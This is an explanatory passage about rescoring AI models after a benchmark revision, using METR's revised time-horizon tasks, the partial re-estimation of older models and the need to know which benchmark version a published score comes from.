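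The last safeguard is to rescore every model on the repaired benchmark, including those whose old scores looked right. The work required depends on what changed. If the owner corrects an answer key and has kept the models' responses, a computer can regrade them in minutes. If the owner changes the instructions, the models have to attempt the task again. In METR's revision, 73 tasks were new and 40 had new definitions, so about half of the 228 tasks needed fresh runs for every model. Another 13 tasks changed only in their human time estimates and didn't need new runs.

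Rescoring every model may also be impossible. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models with old time horizons. Of the rest, some were no longer publicly available, some needed major changes to the scaffold, and others had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend. For its trend since 2019, METR combined old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new ones for later models. The doubling time stayed at about 196 days, but this is weak evidence that the revision had no effect, because the earliest estimates had not changed.

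An evaluator who uses published scores to set an expected range needs to know which benchmark version they come from. If she compared GPT-5's old time horizon of 138 minutes with a new measurement of 214 minutes, she might look for a fault in the run or conclude that the model had improved, even though METR had only changed the tasks.
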